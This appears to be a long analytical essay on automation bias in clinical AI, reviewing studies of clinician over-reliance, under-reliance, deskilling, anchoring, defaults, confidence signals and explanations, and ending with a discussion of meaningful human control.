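Radiologists have been the subjects of some of the most striking experiments. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

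| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists graded more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop in accuracy does not carry over to real clinics, where a system that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long and mistakes have consequences for patients.

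Taib and colleagues (2026) studied errors of omission. As Sánchez reports, ten breast-screening readers from the English health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. Unlike the Pakistani trial, this experiment had a baseline, because the same people also read the same images unaided. However, it was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

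Less experienced doctors seem most at risk. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead to clinically important errors in reading tissue slides, including missed cancers, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. But less experienced doctors may also benefit most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI for detecting collapsed lungs, cites Taiwanese research in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. Keeping such tools from junior doctors would therefore protect them from the AI's mistakes but also deprive them of its help. Experienced doctors can benefit too, as the collapsed lung study also found a gain of 42.6 percentage points among emergency specialists on subtle cases.

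Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when a system is wrong, but whether it does more harm than good also depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose that a screening AI misses 10 of 100 cancers and that readers respond as they did in the eye-tracking study. They will find about four of those 10 cancers with the AI and seven without it, so over-reliance makes them miss about three more. The programme will still find more cancers with the AI if it helps readers find more than three extra among the other 90.

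In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support increased cancer detection overall, although some radiologists may well have missed cancers because the AI did not flag them. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group. In the completed trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was the same. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Nobody knows yet whether the extra detections reduce deaths from breast cancer.

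### When clinicians reject correct advice

Suppose that an AI gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. A clinician accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Whenever she rejects a wrong answer, she finds the right one herself, and whenever she rejects a right answer, she gets the case wrong. Then

correct cases = 90 × 0.95 + 10 × (1 − 0.60) = 85.5 + 4 = 89.5.

The clinician and the AI together do slightly worse than the AI alone. She corrects four of its mistakes but spoils 4.5 of its right answers. If she accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, she would correct eight mistakes, and the pair would get 93.5 cases right. Small changes in her habits can make a large difference:

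| Clinician | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Correct cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Often misses the AI's mistakes | 95% | 60% | 89.5 |
| Catches most of the mistakes | 95% | 20% | 93.5 |
| Rarely rejects a right answer | 99% | 60% | 93.1 |
| Distrusts the AI | 80% | 20% | 80 |

The clinician who distrusts the AI is as good at catching its mistakes as the one who scores 93.5, but she scores far lower because she rejects a fifth of its right answers. The clinician in the fourth row accepts most of the wrong answers, yet she scores almost as well as the one who catches most of them, because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones. If a campaign against over-reliance makes clinicians more suspicious of all advice, they may therefore lose more right answers than they gain.

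In general, if p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right answers the clinician accepts and w the share of wrong ones, the pair's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If an AI is right in 98 of 100 cases and a clinician rejects 5% of its right answers, she introduces 4.9 errors. She can correct at most the AI's two mistakes, so the pair cannot match the AI alone. According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA argues that AI alone does better than humans and AI together once it is consistently better than humans alone.

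The calculation optimistically assumes that the clinician always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. If the clinician who catches most of the mistakes managed this only half of the time, her score would fall from 93.5 to 89.5. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary test. A clinician who uses the AI can score lower than the AI alone and still do better than she would without it. If she would get only 80 cases right without it, 89.5 is a large improvement, even though she over-relies on it in some cases and under-relies on it in others.

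Something like under-reliance may explain the result of a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Fifty American physicians worked on difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better if they had copied its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. Only dismissing a correct suggestion is clearly under-reliance, since a physician who asks a poor question may never see the good answer. A later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement in physicians' performance, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence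 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

*How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* lists several reasons why doctors do not use such tools. They may fail to recognise that an apparently routine case is difficult, or think that they rarely make mistakes. They may also worry that patients and colleagues will think them less competent. Early research suggested that people do judge doctors this way, but more recent studies found that people appreciate professionals who use decision aids. Software that offers advice unasked does not rely on doctors recognising that a case is difficult, but overconfident doctors may still discount the advice.

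### Do clinicians lose their skills?

A clinician can correct an AI's mistakes only if she can do the task herself. If relying on the AI weakens this ability, over-reliance could get worse over time, and patients would be at risk whenever the system was switched off.

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. The main measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the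 first 100 examinations at each centre while the doctors got used to the software.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For comparison, Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight points while it was in use.

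The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients, or for the season, which differed between the two periods. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. She is also unsure whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen purely at random. A group of centres that did not introduce the software would have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway.

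Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for someone to forget what she has done for 28 years. More plausibly, doctors who had got used to waiting for a box on the screen searched less carefully when no box could appear. In that case, they lost vigilance, which they might regain quickly. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missed ones may have been mostly less serious.

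If the drop is real, it also affects the evidence for AI. A trial comparing examinations with and without AI will exaggerate AI's benefit if the same doctors do both and have become worse at working without it. Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou considers it hard to support without examining each trial's design.

### The Norwegian study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

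| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. In each group, three doctors had a lower rate at the end, while others improved or stayed the same. The experienced doctors did not benefit from the software even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been averse to using it, which would be under-reliance, but did not measure this.

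The Norwegian study is not an exact replication of the Polish one, and their results may be compatible. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The choice of measure could also explain the difference. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a similar loss in Norway would hardly show up in a count of larger polyps. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes odds of detection up to 24% lower after AI use, so a moderate loss remains possible.

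Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software's introduction, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a harmful effect of AI. Together, the studies give hospitals a good reason to check periodically how well their doctors work without AI, but they do not establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

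### Skills that trainees never acquire

A trainee who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill that an older colleague could lose. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in more patients while the AI was on, and the researchers had expected the improvement to last. Almost none of it did, once the researchers took into account who had performed each examination. The unadjusted detection rate was 36.3% afterwards, compared with 31.9% at the beginning, but the doctors with the lowest rates performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised the average. There is no sign that the software taught the less experienced doctors to find more polyps by themselves.

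However, each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners. A before-and-after study cannot detect that someone failed to develop a skill, because there is no earlier performance to compare. To detect this, researchers would have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then test both groups without it. Sánchez proposes such a trial, which would randomly assign whole training programmes.

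So far, there are more warnings about over-reliance than measurements of it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a chatbot to get answers may not learn to generate possible diagnoses, put the life-threatening ones first and revise them as new information comes in. Several of the papers it draws on are opinion pieces and surveys. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that few studies have evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

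The two problems also need different responses. An experienced doctor who has become less vigilant may only need regular practice without the software. A trainee who has never worked without it needs someone to teach her the skill, and her supervisor cannot tell that she lacks it from how well she does while the software is on.

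## Suggestions that arrive before the clinician has judged, and ways to slow acceptance

Most predictive functions show an answer before the clinician has formed a view. Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but they don't test whether it would mislead them less if it came later. Testing this requires keeping the advice the same and changing only whether people see it before or after making their own judgment. In experiments that do this, early advice makes people agree with the AI more often but has little effect on their overall accuracy. In this section, "the user" means a clinician, and laypeople appear only for comparison.

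### How an early answer shapes the search for evidence

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first estimate. People adjust their view when they receive new evidence, but often not far enough.

Suppose a patient comes to hospital with chest pain and the software suggests a blood clot in the lung. The doctor asks about long flights, looks for a swollen leg and orders a scan. If she had started from the patient's account, she might have asked whether the pain comes after meals or gets worse when someone presses on the ribs. Her questions were all sensible, but the suggestion affected which ones she left out. Telling her to be more careful may not help if she then looks more carefully for a clot.

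Clinicians can also anchor on their own first idea. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with a language model. The clinicians gave the model plenty of detail but tended to scan its answer for a single cue that confirmed their view and move on. The study was small and did not set out to measure accuracy, but it suggests that clinicians who are asked to judge first may anchor on their own judgment instead of the model's.

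### X-rays of dogs

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of showing AI output before or after clinicians make a provisional judgment. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight had to record provisional answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of radiologists had reported it.

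| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

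Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. This made them slightly more accurate when it was right and slightly less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly differed from the other group's. Accuracy is also a crude measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, more than either group.

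The red triangles give clearer evidence of anchoring. The AI's confidence is almost the same just below the 60% threshold as just above it, but only findings above it get a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Seeing the triangle before judging therefore seems to have added about 13 points to the jump.

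The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. This was probably too few. The AI was right about 94% of the findings and these radiologists about 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. Given its four-point lead, the AI must have been right in about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points and the radiologists in about 3.5, so the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements left unrevised. These figures rely on the panel's verdict, which is an imperfect standard because its members often disagreed among themselves.

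Judging first also seems to have made the radiologists surer of themselves. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. Judging first did not measurably slow them down. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, although individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

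### Photographs of skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions by typing in up to three diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians decided alone, then again with the AI's answer. The others decided with the AI's answer first, then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. Both groups therefore received the same information.

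The physicians who saw the AI's answer first did much better in the first round, because the AI was far better at the task than they were. After the second round, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval from nine points in one direction to five in the other), so a moderate effect remains possible. The order also made no difference to the results of 623 laypeople asked to tell melanoma from harmless moles.

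*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, nevertheless reports that physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". This claim rests on the share of "deferential" participants, those who misjudged every image that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who also received a written explanation from a language model, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first.

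This evidence has two problems. The 153 physicians were divided among eight versions of the experiment, about 19 per version, so 19 points amounts to about four people. The measure also doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from not knowing the diagnosis. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. If they had ignored the AI completely and done equally badly on those images, 70% to 80% of them would still have counted as deferential.

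The physicians' low accuracy without help also makes it harder to tell whether they resisted wrong suggestions. Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient because wrong suggestions hardly reduced their accuracy, but a physician who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the AI's mistake without becoming less accurate. Testing whether physicians resist bad advice requires cases that most of them can solve without help.

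Other research supports giving advice early. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that readers of knee scans and ECGs were more accurate when the AI went first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for letting the human go first. Early advice has more influence, and whether it helps or harms depends on how good the advice is.

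### Replies that arrive already written

A drafted reply anchors the doctor more firmly than a suggested diagnosis, because it also determines which of the patient's concerns are answered and in what tone. Suppose a man asks for a refill of his painkillers and mentions in passing that his stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The draft confirms the refill and doesn't mention the stools. A doctor who checks what the draft says will find no mistakes. She will notice the omission only if she reads the patient's message as though she had to answer it herself.

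In 2024 Chen and colleagues had cancer doctors answer simulated patient questions, both on their own and by editing a draft from GPT-4. The edited replies were longer than the ones doctors wrote on their own and closer in content to the drafts. This similarity isn't necessarily bad, since a draft can remind a busy doctor to explain what to do if symptoms get worse, but it means the draft influenced the advice as well as the wording.

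Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in some of the draft replies in a simulated inbox to test whether primary care doctors would catch them. Most of the doctors missed errors, and they sent a good share of the faulty drafts unchanged. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because the doctors knew that no patient would read their replies, or understate it, because doctors handle a real inbox alongside a full day of appointments.

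Hospitals that use drafting tools can easily count how many drafts doctors send unedited, but over-reliance can't be judged from this number alone, because a good draft should go out unedited. A better measure is whether doctors change faulty drafts more often than sound ones. To measure this, a hospital has to know which drafts were faulty. It could have a second doctor review a random sample, reading the patient's message before the draft.

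The low use of drafts in live pilots limits the harm for now. If the drafts improve, doctors will probably use them more and get less practice at spotting the remaining errors.

### Orders and doses that are already filled in

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody changes it. In a prescribing system, it might be a dose, a number of tablets or a ticked box for a blood test. Chiu and colleagues (2018) found that doctors prescribed fewer opioid pills after operations once a hospital group lowered the number its records system filled in automatically. Doctors could still enter the old number with a few keystrokes.

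A default can influence a doctor because changing it takes effort, because the doctor reads it as the hospital's recommendation, or because the doctor doesn't notice it. These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards. In the experiment with dogs' X-rays, for example, the slider for each finding's likelihood started at 0%, and about three quarters of the final estimates were still 0%. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists were certain that a finding was absent or had not bothered to move the slider. Most of the findings were absent, so both explanations are plausible.

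A doctor can accept a default she barely notices and still be the one who chose it. Experienced doctors do many things without thinking about them, and we don't usually conclude that someone else decided. A better test than whether she thought about it is what she would have done with a different patient. Suppose she signs the usual dose for a healthy man. If she would have stopped and lowered it for a man with failing kidneys, her judgement still governs the prescription, although she gave it little attention. If she would have signed the same dose for both, the person who set the default made the decision.

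Hospitals can apply this test to their own records by checking how often doctors change a default for patients who clearly need something else. A default that nearly everyone accepts may be excellent, but if doctors also accept it for patients it does not suit, the hospital has made the doctors' decision for them.

Predictive defaults are harder to supervise than fixed ones. If the system always fills in the same dose, a doctor can learn which patients it is wrong for. If the software predicts a dose for each patient, she may assume that it already accounts for the patient's kidney function, so she has less reason to check and no simple rule for when she should. Removing defaults altogether would not solve the problem, because doctors would sometimes mistype the doses they had to enter by hand.

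### Recording a judgement first, or waiting

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded her own. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing hers, and the hospital can use her recorded answer to see how often the AI changes decisions. In the X-ray experiment, this did not take noticeably more time. But the radiologists then disregarded the AI, including in many cases where it was right, and gave it much lower ratings for speeding up their work.

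People may stick to a recorded answer because they have already put effort into it or because changing it feels like admitting a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues suggest instead showing radiologists the AI's output from the start, but requiring them to write down their reasons if they disagree with a high-confidence output about a critical finding. Alternatively, a second radiologist could settle such disagreements. Both ideas would limit the extra effort to a few cases, but the researchers did not test them.

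Designers could also change what the AI offers after the clinician has judged. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the skin study, Zewe suggests that users should give a hypothesis first and the AI should then point out other conditions to consider. A doctor might find it easier to accept an addition to her list than a contradiction. This also remains untested.

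Forced pauses work less directly. The software might load slowly, or give advice only when the user asks for it. In experiments that Fogliato and colleagues review, such obstacles improved people's decisions and made them rely less on the AI, but took extra time. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) also found that people trusted the assistant less and were less willing to work with it. Most of this research has used laypeople, who have no established routine for the task.

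A pause can help only if the doctor thinks about the case during it. A doctor who waits ten seconds for an answer may consider the patient or may read another message. If the answer is already on the screen and the software only blocks the "accept" button, her judgment is already anchored to that answer, and the delay may only annoy her. Doctors who face the same delay dozens of times a day will probably learn to get past it without thinking.

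### Signals of confidence

Slowing clinicians down equally on every suggestion wastes effort on the good ones. A confidence signal is meant to direct their attention to the suggestions most likely to be wrong, and so help them judge how much to trust each one.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, tested such a signal in a follow-up to the Pakistani trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The intervention group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three language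 models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues call the approach a scalable way to preserve clinical judgement.

The abstract does not report results separately for the flawed and sound cases. Some of the gain may have come from physicians who saw a green light and accepted good advice they would otherwise have doubted. That would also be useful, but it would not reduce automation bias. No group received only the reminder or only the traffic light, so the trial cannot show which part worked.

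A larger doubt is that the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, and the other models could check the altered text independently. In practice, language models may share mistakes because they have learnt from similar material. If ChatGPT makes a mistake that the other three would also make, the light turns green for a wrong answer, which could be worse than having no light. A trial with ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious this problem is.

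The traffic light was also more than a nudge. A nudge normally changes how people see a choice without giving them much new information, but the traffic light gave physicians a second opinion from three other systems. Running those systems adds to its cost. The abstract does not report whether the physicians took longer.

Colours and thresholds can exaggerate small differences in confidence. The red triangle in the X-ray experiment made a few points look like the difference between yes and no. With a traffic light, a doctor might check an amber suggestion thoroughly but hardly read a green one that scored only slightly higher. A plain percentage avoids this, but the clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues interviewed disliked probabilistic language.

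### Explanations

When an AI explains its answer, a clinician can in principle check the answer by checking the explanation. The explanation can be a heatmap highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI, a set of similar images with known diagnoses, or reasons written by a language model.

Spitzer and colleagues compared different kinds of written explanation by having 101 American radiologists assess 20 cases each. Each case included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification of each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

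| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right and well explained | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right but badly explained | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
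| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when both it and the explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right, but their figures give limited support to this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They also repeated a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors than when it did not. If they had been checking the reasoning, errors in it would probably have made them more doubtful.

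Some of the advantage must have come from GPT-4 itself, which was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this accuracy from that of the explanations. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the output was correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, but this excluded cases in which the AI made the most difference. The result may be useful to a hospital either way, because the hospital can ask for the more accurate output, but it is weaker evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors.

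The list of five did surprisingly badly. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the radiologists usually repeated it, even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they do not settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop looking for a sixth possibility. This is a reason for caution about the proposal that the AI should suggest further conditions after the clinician has judged. A list might still work better once she has her own diagnosis to compare it with, but that would need a separate experiment.

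In the skin study, explanations did not make the physicians more accurate either. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's bare prediction and 17.7 points with a language model's explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable in practice, because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

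Laypeople reacted to the explanations quite differently. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with written explanations and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanations and by 14.6 without them. The explanations did more good than harm overall because the AI was right about 10 of the 12 images, and the average gain was 7.7 points with them and 4.8 without. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, they would lose 3.9 points with the explanations and 3.0 without them.

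Studies in the wider literature measure safety much less often than approval. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions reported an improvement. Only six studies measured safety; two found a benefit and two found harm. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in the clinic and found none that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

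### When friction is worth its cost

Clinicians have good reason to object to all of this. They are short of time, and most suggestions from a good system are right, so most checks will find nothing. A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost adds up. Suppose that a check takes 20 seconds, that 5% of suggestions are wrong, and that the check catches 30% of the errors a doctor would otherwise have accepted. If she would have accepted them all, then

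time per error caught = 20 seconds ÷ (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 1,333 seconds,

or about 22 minutes. This is a bargain if the error is a tenfold overdose and a waste if it is a clumsy sentence. For drafted messages, a 20-second check would also use up more than twice the nine seconds that Memorial Hermann reports saving with each draft.

Now suppose that a confidence signal flags a tenth of the suggestions and that this tenth contains half of the errors. A quarter of the flagged suggestions are wrong, so a doctor who checks only those spends less than five minutes per error caught. She catches half as many errors as she would by checking everything, in a tenth of the time. The benefit depends on how good the signal is, so it matters whether the traffic light flags real errors as reliably as planted ones.

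Spending longer on a case can be worthwhile. Rahdari and colleagues describe a trial in which 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and further tests. Those who had GPT-4 spent longer on each case and scored higher, but they spent the extra time considering the case rather than waiting for a button to become active.

The objection to slowing acceptance is strongest in emergencies, because it delays good advice as well as bad. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's answer at once made much better first decisions than those who had to judge alone. During a cardiac arrest, a doctor may not have a chance to revise her first decision. If the advice is reliable enough to use, she should see it immediately, and the hospital should test the system beforehand and review its mistakes afterwards.

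Many cases that sound urgent still leave time to check the alert. Correct alerts from Epic's sepsis model, for example, typically came hours ahead, so a doctor loses little by taking a minute to examine the patient. She can also start with steps that do little harm if the alert is wrong, such as taking blood for tests, and save the check for the decision to treat, which is hard to reverse. The check then doesn't delay the first response.

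Clinicians may already be careful with the most serious findings, so friction may be more useful elsewhere. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 67% of the flagged findings that were critical for the animal, compared with 65% in the group that judged first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this analysis only after seeing their main results, so this evidence is tentative.

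Doctors may also resist some kinds of advice without the software prompting them to. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if AI suggested that an apparently harmless lesion was malignant. When AI suggested that an apparently malignant lesion was harmless, 73% said they would be no less likely to take one. If they act as they say, such a tool will lead to unnecessary biopsies more often than missed ones, and an extra check would be more useful before a biopsy than before sending a patient home without one.

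Friction is probably most valuable where a mistake would do serious harm but the case looks routine. When software fills in a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, it looks like any other dose, so the doctor has no reason to slow down. If the records system interrupts her only when the dose conflicts with the patient's latest kidney test, she gets a specific reason to stop and can treat most other patients without interruption.

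## Meaningful human control and responsibility

A doctor who approves every order that a system prepares may still have very little control over what happens to her patients. Slowing her down helps only if she knows enough to change the outcome when she should. A clinician may control an implant well, however, even if she leaves it alone after programming it. Philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" to discuss what counts as control in such cases, and they connect it with responsibility because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control. In this section, "the user" means a clinician when we discuss orders and diagnoses, and a patient when we discuss implants.

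### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should keep such control over the use of force, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed one, intended for civilian machines too. They begin with three reasons why having a human in the loop is not enough. She may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters. She may lack the information or the options to do anything except press a button when a light comes on. Or she may have the information and the options but misjudge what the machine can do.

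Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. The system includes the people and the rules as well as the software. To test for tracking, one can ask whether a drug order would have changed if the patient had been allergic to the drug, and whether it would have gone through if he had not been.

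A program can give the right answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that learnt to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The first version of Epic's sepsis model could have had a similar flaw, since it may partly have been detecting doctors' suspicions.

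A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and realises that others may rightly hold her responsible for them. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a pilot who leaves an emergency manoeuvre to a collision-avoidance system should have made sure before the flight that the system would let her do her duty. She cannot inspect everything herself, so she depends on engineers and mechanics, and the designers owe her a system she can reasonably check.

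A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a hospital manager fully understands a piece of software and uses it to send patients home too early to free up beds, he controls it and deserves the blame. The account also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, because both depend on the setting. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a service robot in healthcare to respond more to a user's distress than a service robot in a shop.

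### Two hundred orders a day

Suppose a charting tool queues 200 orders a day for a hospital doctor, and none takes effect until she approves it. She needs ten minutes to review them at three seconds each, but more than an hour at 20 seconds each, and she does not have that long. One of the orders is a blood test for an old man who told a nurse that morning that he wanted no more needles. The nurse wrote this down, but the tool does not use nurses' notes. The doctor approves the test, though she would have cancelled it if she had known about his wish.

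Tracking failed because the order did not reflect the man's wish. The doctor could have cancelled the test, but that makes no difference, because nothing brought his wish to her attention. If the tool had found the note and shown it to her, or had dropped the order, the system as a whole would have responded to his wish even if she was approving orders without much thought that day. A system can respond to human reasons through a doctor's attention, but this is unreliable when she has 200 orders a day to approve.

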